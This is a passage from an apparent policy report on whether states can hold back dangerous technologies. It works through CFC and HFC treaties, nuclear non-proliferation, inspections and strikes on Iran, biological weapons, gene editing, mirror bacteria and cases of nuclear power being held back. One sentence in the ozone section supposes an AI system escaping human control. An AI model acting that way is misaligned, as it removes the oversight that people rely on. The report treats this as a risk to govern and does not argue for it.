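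Both treaties covered HFCs, so these gases allow a closer comparison. Kyoto included them in its targets for greenhouse gases, yet consumption was still growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016. It began to fall within eight years of the Kigali Amendment, which brought HFCs under the ozone treaty. The gases were the same, so their chemistry can't explain the difference. The ozone treaty limited what a modest number of factories made and sold. It also set limits for developing countries and helped pay for meeting them. But better substitutes also became available in those years, and the European Union had its own rules, so the new treaty terms don't explain the whole decline.

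Kyoto also showed how payments can backfire. It let factories in developing countries earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste product of making a refrigerant. Michael Wara estimated in *Nature* in 2007 that the credits would bring in about €4.7 billion for work that should cost less than €100 million. Some plants could earn more from destroying the waste than from selling the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to produce more of both. The Multilateral Fund largely avoided this by paying the cost of conversion instead of a market price for each ton.

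### Coercion and liberty

The ozone treaty's trade ban covered only certain chemicals and products containing them, so a country could refuse to join and continue most of its trade. No army or world police enforced the treaty. By the definitions used here, the ban was an incentive, though a poor country that relied on imported refrigerants was less free to refuse than a large producer.

The treaty does limit sovereignty in one unusual way, because a two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for a substance the treaty already covers and bind the countries that voted against the change. But the parties have so far relied on consensus. In July 2026 an official warned delegates that a contested committee seat might force the first vote in the treaty's 40-year history. A country can withdraw with a year's notice once it has been bound for four years.

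Within countries, the restrictions were coercive. Customs officers seized smuggled CFCs, and courts imprisoned smugglers. But the police could concentrate on factories, ports and dealers without watching ordinary people, whose main loss was paying more for some products. In 2015, Anupam Jena and colleagues found that the average amount privately insured patients paid for an asthma inhaler rose from about $14 to $25 when the United States banned CFC inhalers at the end of 2008. The increase was a burden on people who need an inhaler to breathe, but it had none of the features of authoritarian control.

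### How much one case can prove

The ozone treaty's success refutes the claim that states never give up a useful technology without a ruler over them. But we can't tell from one case how often they will, especially since people study this treaty because it worked.

Governments signed before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic hole, and before several industries knew how they would manage without CFCs, so the case was harder than it looks in hindsight. However, they were giving up only a family of chemicals and could keep refrigeration. The harm also built up slowly, so six years of cheating delayed the recovery but did not ruin it. Six years could be far too long with an engineered virus or an AI system that escaped control.

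CFCs also gave no country a military advantage, so a government could stop making them without fearing attack by a neighbour that kept some. The Multilateral Fund could compensate a refrigerator factory by paying for new machinery, but a state that gives up a weapon needs another source of security, which is much harder for others to provide.

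## Nuclear weapons: bargains, inspections and threats

Restraint is harder with nuclear weapons than with CFCs, because a state that forgoes them may be risking its security. Yet most states that could build them have not done so, even without a world government to force them to hold back.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand them over to an international authority. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the offer to a report that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other experts wrote for the State Department that March. The experts thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed a United Nations authority that would own every uranium mine and do all the dangerous work itself, while countries ran power stations on fuel it supplied. It would spread its plants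 among several countries so that if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, none would gain a large advantage.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN in June, made it tougher. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied a few days later with a plan that put the steps in the opposite order.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
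| American bombs | Handed over in the last stage | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment for violators | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly by atomic attack | Whatever each country's own law provides |
| Security Council veto | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Baruch's would have let the United States find out what the Soviet Union had and then back out, keeping its own bombs. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that it would have to give up both before bargaining began. The United States would have given up its bombs under Gromyko's plan while a much larger Soviet army faced Western Europe. In December ten countries voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland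 abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even with a better design. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to trade it away. A better design could still have removed some of the objections. For instance, the quarrel over the veto probably didn't matter, because the only real penalty for a serious breach was war.

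Even two willing governments would have struggled to agree on inspection. Inspections thorough enough to assure Washington that there was no secret Soviet bomb would also have revealed targets for American bombs. If, for example, the United States would accept nothing less than a 90 per cent chance of finding a hidden plant, and the Soviet Union could not safely allow more than 50 per cent, rearranging the stages would not satisfy both.

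The Soviet fear was reasonable. Several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. But at the end of 1947 the United States had only 13 bombs and knew little about where to aim them, and its planners expected the Soviet army to respond to an attack by overrunning much of Europe. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the two countries together had more than 10,000.

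Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. The plan still has admirers, including some who want similar international control of AI, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 attempted much less. It let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, but they promised to pursue disarmament negotiations. Every other member promised never to acquire any. In return, they kept the right to civil nuclear technology, and the more advanced countries agreed to help them obtain it. The treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear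 Risks* (2026).

Both incentives look weaker than they did in 1968. The promise of disarmament has no deadline, and civil nuclear power, which many people expected to transform poor countries, stalled in much of the world. But members also get assurance from each other. A country that would rather not build a bomb, provided its neighbours don't, faces a trust dilemma and mainly needs to know that they aren't building one. Argentina and Brazil, which had rival nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants.

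The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body founded in 1957, carries out inspections for most members. A state first declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the state's accounts, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved it. They look for losses large enough to matter. For highly enriched uranium, the agency's threshold is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion.

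This method works only on what a state declares. In the 1980s Iraq passed its inspections while running a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings that inspectors had no right to enter. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency drew up an additional agreement that lets it visit undeclared places and look for traces of nuclear work. States can decline to sign this agreement. They can also leave the treaty on three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

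The agency cannot force anyone to comply. Its board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, where the five permitted nuclear powers each have a veto.

### Security guarantees

The treaty does not protect a country from a neighbour that already has the bomb. The United States has promised in separate agreements to defend Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO, if necessary with nuclear weapons, so these allies can have some of the benefits of a bomb without owning one.

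A security guarantee is a side payment that can be withdrawn, so it can also be used as a threat. In the mid-1970s South Korea tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, the other main bomb material, from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger reactor loans and the alliance, and South Korea cancelled it in 1976. Its government could have gone ahead with the purchase, but it would have risked facing North Korea alone, so the threat was close to coercion.

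Guarantees also depend on an ally's trust that an American president would risk American cities to defend it, and would still do so after the next election. BASIC's *Broken Promises on Disarmament*, an analysis of the 2026 treaty review, lists South Korea among the countries that might now keep open the option of building a bomb.

### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted" by the feeling that the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to ten by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. By 1975 there were six or seven, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device but not yet built an arsenal. There are now nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

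Kennedy's numbers were a warning rather than a careful forecast. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he described what might happen "unless we are successful". The gap between 25 and nine is therefore a poor measure of what the treaty achieved, though it is often treated as one. Many of the countries he worried about might never have built a bomb even without the treaty, because a bomb is expensive, provokes neighbours and may never be useful. To find out what held countries back, researchers have compared those that sought the bomb with those that didn't.

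### What the statistics can explain

Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the poor record of sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes leaves out most of their successes, because governments that give in to the threat are never sanctioned. Suppose 100 governments want a bomb. Ninety depend heavily on the United States and drop the idea when it threatens sanctions. The other ten go ahead, the United States sanctions them all, and one gives in. Counting only the sanctions imposed would give a success rate of 10 per cent, although the policy stopped 91 of the 100 governments.

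Miller thinks something like this began in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat credible. He finds that since then only isolated regimes with little to lose have sought nuclear weapons. His evidence includes data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and the histories of South Korea and Taiwan, which both gave up weapons programmes under American pressure.

The pattern fits the game at the start of this report, in which nobody has to impose a penalty that works. But other explanations are hard to rule out. Countries that depend on the United States for their security have more to lose by angering it, but they also have less need of a bomb because the United States protects them. Also in the 1970s, more countries joined the treaty, and the main exporters of nuclear equipment agreed on stricter rules after India's test in 1974.

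Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in 2014 that countries with security guarantees were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Gene Gerzhoy's 2015 study concluded that the United States kept West Germany from getting the bomb partly by threatening to withdraw its protection. Britain and France both tested bombs while in NATO, so a guarantee doesn't always satisfy an ally that can build its own bomb.

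The treaty's main reward, help with civil nuclear technology, may also help countries build the weapons they have renounced. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries receiving such help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to get them. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

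In *Correspondence*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) disputed Fuhrmann's article. One difficulty with such comparisons is that a government already considering a bomb has good reason to seek civil help, so the ambition may cause the agreement rather than the reverse. Kroenig's own research points to a narrower danger, the transfer of especially sensitive technology.

Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries producing nuclear electricity, or building reactors to do so, were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. Among countries with weapons programmes, those that also had nuclear energy were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepts that a nuclear industry makes a bomb technically easier, but argues that it also attracts inspectors and spies and gives a country more to lose from sanctions, such as a foreign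 supplier cutting off fuel.

Both findings could be true, because Fuhrmann counted agreements and Miller counted power programmes. So few countries have ever sought a bomb that a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Still, Miller's explanation suggests that side payments work better when the technology needs continuing supplies than when it is given outright. Both kinds make the recipient more capable, but the first also gives the donor something to withhold.

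That leverage may be shrinking. Bell and Tretter (2023) expect that the United States will find it harder to make and uphold deals with countries that might seek the bomb, and will have to "pay more" for the deals it gets.

### Attacks on nuclear sites

Some governments have used force after incentives failed, or instead of waiting for them to work. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, before it had begun operating. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. Many of the targets in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were also officially peaceful and under safeguards.

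*Revisiting Osirak*, a 2011 article by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer that used new Iraqi sources, found that the raid had mixed results, though it is often called a success because Iraq never got the bomb. The attack pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route, but it also set off a secret weapons programme that hadn't existed before, and ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The programme ended only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and inspectors dismantled what was left. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

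In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, enough for power stations, and accepted close inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran later began enriching to 60 per cent, from which little further work is needed to reach the 90 per cent used in weapons. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of this material, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly ten times the IAEA's threshold of 25 kilograms.

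Inspectors were then visiting Iranian sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. That month Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, along with sites at Isfahan. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in response, and European governments then brought back UN sanctions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The most intense fighting died down in April, but the United States and Iran have not agreed on any limits to Iran's nuclear work.

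In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material to weapons. It had lost track of the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. According to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*, it also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it has never inspected. But the agency's head told the Security Council in October that he had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair any of the damaged sites, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

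The strikes therefore damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium but also caused the rest of the world to lose track of the uranium Iran already had. Nobody outside Iran can say whether the strikes delayed a bomb or persuaded its leaders to build one. Iran refuses to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites until the war is definitively over, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for attacks. The Soviet Union had much the same fear in 1946. Bombing a country that had let inspectors in also makes other countries less willing to admit them.

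### South Africa and Ukraine

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It made six in secret during the 1980s, dismantled them around 1990, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and told the world about them in 1993. IAEA inspectors checked the records and remaining material.

Foreign pressure had made South Africa poorer and more isolated, but the sanctions were aimed mainly at apartheid. Its military fears had also faded as Cuban troops left nearby Angola and the Cold War ended. The white government may have preferred not to leave nuclear weapons to its successors. South Africa gained diplomatically from disarming and no enemy took advantage, but a country with a hostile nuclear neighbour could not count on the same result.

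When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil, along with many smaller ones. Ukraine sent them to Russia over the next five years. In return, it received reactor fuel made from warhead uranium and American money for dismantling missiles. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

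Ukraine might not have been able to deter Russia by keeping the warheads. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time and money to make the weapons usable, while Russia and the United States both pressed it to give them up. Ukraine received the fuel and money, but Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders. The memorandum committed the United States and Britain to little more than consulting and going to the Security Council. As with the deposits Assadi suggested, a payment works best when the payer can't take it back later.

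Ukraine's fate could lead other countries to demand larger rewards for nuclear restraint. Suppose a country would lose 100 in an invasion and gain 5 from the reward for disarming. Disarming is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of invasion by less than 5 percentage points. A government that concludes from Ukraine that disarming would raise the chance by 15 points will want a reward three times as large.

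Libya is a similar cautionary example. It gave up an early-stage weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea kept its weapons and has not been attacked. These comparisons exaggerate the value of a bomb, because North Korea could also devastate Seoul with ordinary artillery. But a frightened government may still conclude that a bomb would protect it from attack.

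### The treaty in 2026

The two largest arsenals have shrunk greatly, which is some evidence that even armed rivals can bargain. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,241 in January 2025, a fall of over 80 per cent. The end of the Cold War made much of this reduction possible, and a series of treaties set limits that each side could check. The United States and Russia hold about 90 per cent of the remaining warheads, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

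New START, the last of those treaties, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. At the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that spring, Russia and China were still urging the United States to consider the offer, as Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

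That conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The immediate obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on naming Iran, which Iran refused to accept. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites.

According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five permitted nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments that would have reduced the number and importance of their weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and these powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks. InDepthNews quotes the American delegation's closing statement: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty".

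The treaty's obligations are still in force, and the members plan to meet again in 2031. No country left the treaty after the earlier failures in 2015 and 2022. But the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the nuclear powers not to assume that other countries will keep their side of the bargain if the nuclear powers don't keep theirs.

### Unequal bargains and secret states

Nuclear restraint has always relied on more than one method. For Japan and South Korea it has mostly been a bargain, for Argentina and Brazil an agreement with each other, and for Iraq and Iran it has involved force. The rules are also unequal well beyond the privileges written into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India never joined the treaty and has tested bombs, yet in 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to sell it civil nuclear technology. Israel, which also never joined, has bombed reactors or enrichment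 plants in countries that did.

This inequality may have made the system workable, because the most powerful states had a strong interest in enforcing rules that left them armed. It also gives everyone else a lasting reason to resent them. No one had the power to rule all the participants, so the system never became global authoritarian control, though people still suffered under bombing and sanctions. The system was also easier to enforce because real nuclear bombs, unlike the one of glass and metal that Bostrom imagined, require material from large plants that inspectors or satellites have some chance of finding.

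In the countries that built them, nuclear weapons gave the government more power over its own citizens. The Manhattan Project, which built the first American bombs, employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the programme under civilian control, but it also made information about building bombs secret from the moment anyone produced it. The Act allowed the death penalty for passing on such information with intent to harm the United States. In the Soviet Union, prisoners built much of the nuclear industry.

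Secrecy around the Manhattan Project often protected officials better than it protected technical information. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that the American government's published account of the project helped Soviet scientists, and that the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the project injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without their informed consent. The public learned the patients' identities only in the 1990s.

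American voters could still replace the government that kept these secrets, so this was not authoritarian control by the definitions used here. But they could not hold officials to account for things they didn't know about. An American president alone can also order a nuclear attack, without the consent of Congress, the courts or the cabinet.

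## Biology and the wider record of technologies held back

Restraint is harder to check in biology than in uranium enrichment. Inspectors have some chance of finding an enrichment plant, but a dangerous microbe can grow in a room that looks like any other laboratory. Scientists have tried to restrain themselves, governments have signed a treaty, and national courts have punished an offender, with very different results.

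### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another and have bacteria copy the result, which they called recombinant DNA. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain might escape and spread. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter about the danger, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

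The signers admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the pause to last only until somebody had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. Berg (2004) recalled in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that many scientists protested but everyone observed the pause. It was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

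The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers, officials and journalists, and agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched four levels of precaution to four levels of risk. The lowest level required lab coats and banned eating in the laboratory, while the highest required airlocks and showers. Agreement was easier because biologists expected that they would soon have weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines, and laboratories that ignored them risked losing their federal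 grants.

The people who observed the pause gave up only a few kinds of experiment for a few months, and nobody was yet selling anything made with recombinant DNA. Herbert Boyer, one of the signers, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Researchers also had a selfish reason to act first. *Trust in Science* (2017) quotes Berg's remark that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Some nevertheless thought caution would sacrifice too much. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that at an earlier meeting at Asilomar, Francis Black of Yale warned that precautions would delay the control of cancer and that scientists ought to accept some risk.

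The danger turned out to be small. Berg wrote that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. The pause is good evidence that a small profession can stop briefly when its leaders ask, but it was never tested against a large profit or a military rival. Berg doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes, in which money and religious conviction had already divided people.

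### A treaty without inspections

Critics later faulted the Asilomar participants for ignoring biological warfare. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after they met, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. The United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969. It had nuclear weapons and did not want to show poorer enemies a cheap substitute.

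The convention provides for no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made medicines and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

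Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. If his superiors believed the same, they were acting partly from the fear that drives a trust dilemma, and inspections might have reassured them. But they may simply have wanted an advantage over countries that kept their word, in which case only a penalty would have changed their minds.

Biological weapons programmes are hard to inspect for because the tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats but could expose secrets from drug companies and biodefence research. Secret production of CFC-11 was easier to catch because the gas drifted abroad, where it could be measured.

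The convention may still have done some good. No government now openly claims to have biological weapons, and the shared rule gives states that never wanted them a reason not to reconsider. But most of those states placed little value on what they gave up. The Soviet Union wanted biological weapons badly and continued its program after signing.

### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls could pass the changes, including any mistakes, on to their own children.

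Scientists had anticipated heritable editing, and some of those who led the recombinant DNA pause also joined the calls to hold off on it, as *Trust in Science* points out. This time the profession's disapproval was not enough, because a single scientist, He Jiankui, could ignore it. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already ruled out pregnancies with edited embryos but carried no specific criminal penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court instead convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China then changed its criminal law, and since 2021 anyone who implants an edited embryo can face up to seven years in prison.

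Many other countries have similar rules. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it. These bans are coercive, but like the ban on CFC smuggling, they do not require monitoring ordinary people, who cannot edit an embryo at home.

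The authorities learned of He's work largely because he wanted recognition for it. A clinic that wanted only paying customers would have less reason to publicize its work. In 2025 an American company called Preventive said it had raised $30 million from investors to study whether embryo editing can be made safe, and at least two other start-ups had announced similar aims. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates. If one country hosts such clinics, bans elsewhere will mainly make customers travel further.

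However, a few violations would not defeat the purpose of these bans, because each could harm only the edited child and that child's descendants. By contrast, a ban on something that could spread by itself has to work nearly every time.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, while DNA uses right-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, these forms would be reversed. Immune systems and the viruses that keep bacteria in check recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

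The scientists thought it would take at least ten years to build a mirror cell. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless new evidence showed that mirror life would be safe. One of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave the project up.

People would lose little for now by not creating living mirror cells. Drug companies are interested in mirror molecules because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without such cells. As with some uses of CFCs, people can get most of the benefit without the danger.

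In February 2025, participants at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference called on scientists not to create mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium the same year. Neither group can enforce its advice. Scientists also disagree about where to stop. Some want to build a mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, because it would make mirror drugs much cheaper, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. So far, the agreement is about a distant goal that few people support, and it will be harder to maintain if someone can profit from the steps that lead there.

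### Collecting the cases

A few famous examples may give a misleading picture, so some researchers have tried to collect many. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, describes his collection of about 160 candidate cases. Many of them needed much more analysis, and he rated the strength of restraint in each by his own judgement.

Technologies have been held back for widely varying reasons. English investors did not put money into mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had banned them. The Soviet Union dropped a plan for a national computer network. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. The physicist Edward Teller's design for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima,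 was never built. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began were also held back.

Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, partly because history books say much more about weapons that were built than about those that weren't. People also tend to assume that the abandoned projects they do hear about could never have worked.

Some of the technologies Maas includes were poor products. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Maas says electric cars lost out because Americans came to see petrol engines as more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also much worse than a tank of petrol. If a technology failed because it was a poor product, its absence doesn't show whether people can resist a good one.

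AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to exclude such failures. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones to study. Three of the results appear in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*:

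| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main obstacle | Held back since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups | 1974 |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Politics and regulation | 1964, 1987 or 2011, depending on the country |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards | 1974 |

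Geoengineering by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and gain a large country at least tens of billions. On those figures, one country could profit from doing it alone. But governments may not have been tempted yet, because the particles would work within months or years, so a government that wants them can wait until warming becomes more costly.

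In a challenge trial, doctors vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them. Such a trial takes about two months, while the ordinary trials of the first COVID-19 vaccines took four. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that saving two months would have prevented 90,000 to 110,000 American deaths. Its second method, which compares deaths before and after vaccines arrived, gives only about 20,000. Researchers have used challenge trials for dozens of other diseases, so the method was not abandoned altogether.

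The companies had good reason to hurry, since Pfizer or Moderna could have earned billions more by finishing early. The ethics boards that approve trials had no such reason, because they get little of the credit when a trial succeeds but take the blame when a volunteer dies. Giving a decision to people who gain nothing from going ahead can therefore produce restraint without threatening anybody, but it can also block things that would save lives, as it may have done here.

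AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* raises one main doubt about all three cases, which is who could have collected the value. Society may have given up $1 trillion while no single decision-maker gave up more than $10 billion.

### How American nuclear power stalled

Jeffrey Heninger, who did the AI Impacts case studies, drew a broader conclusion from them in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* (2023). The United States opened almost no newly begun nuclear power stations in the 45 years after 1978. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, then three years old, kept adding safety rules until new plants were no longer profitable, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone told in 1978 only that so few stations would open might have guessed that a nuclear war or a police state was coming.

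AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023) reports that nobody has completed an American reactor whose construction began after 1978, apart from two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. It also reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost 9 times as much. Rules that changed during construction were especially damaging. With fewer plants going up, engineers also had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, which led to further delay.

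Heninger estimated what the United States gave up by not using more nuclear power. American power stations produce about 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, and a fifth of that is 800 million megawatt-hours. If that fifth came from nuclear power instead of coal, and nuclear power were $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper under better rules, the country would save $16 billion a year. Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year.

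These figures are fragile. The $20 rests partly on the work of Jack Devanney, an engineer with a stake in the nuclear industry. If the plants replaced natural gas instead of coal, the direct saving would almost disappear. Most of the remaining benefit would be cleaner air and a cooler climate, which an electricity company cannot sell. High interest rates and slower growth in demand had also made large power stations a worse investment by the late 1970s. Regulation clearly raised the cost of reactors, but a company that dropped one may not have given up much profit.

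American rules also did not stop other countries from using nuclear power. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from it, and China and India are building many reactors. Italy closed its plants after a referendum in 1987. Germany closed its last ones in 2023, even though one study estimated that closing half of them led to more than $3 billion in costs and 1,100 deaths a year. Reactors were much the same everywhere, so these differences show that voters and officials can decide whether to use a technology, but not that one country's rules can hold back the rest of the world. Heninger argues that restrictions in the leading country do slow invention everywhere, because clusters of expertise rarely move abroad intact, and that most countries now building reactors use designs from before 1970.

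Even in the United States, the restraint on nuclear power may be ending because the incentives have changed. AI data centres need a great deal of electricity. AEI, a think tank that wants more reactors, reports in *America's AI future rests on nuclear power* that technology companies are creating steady demand, that the Trump administration has made nuclear expansion a priority and that the regulator has begun to modernize its procedures. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that the rush is undermining nuclear regulation and criticizes the use of generative AI to speed up licensing.

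### Would a lasting AI ban need a police state?

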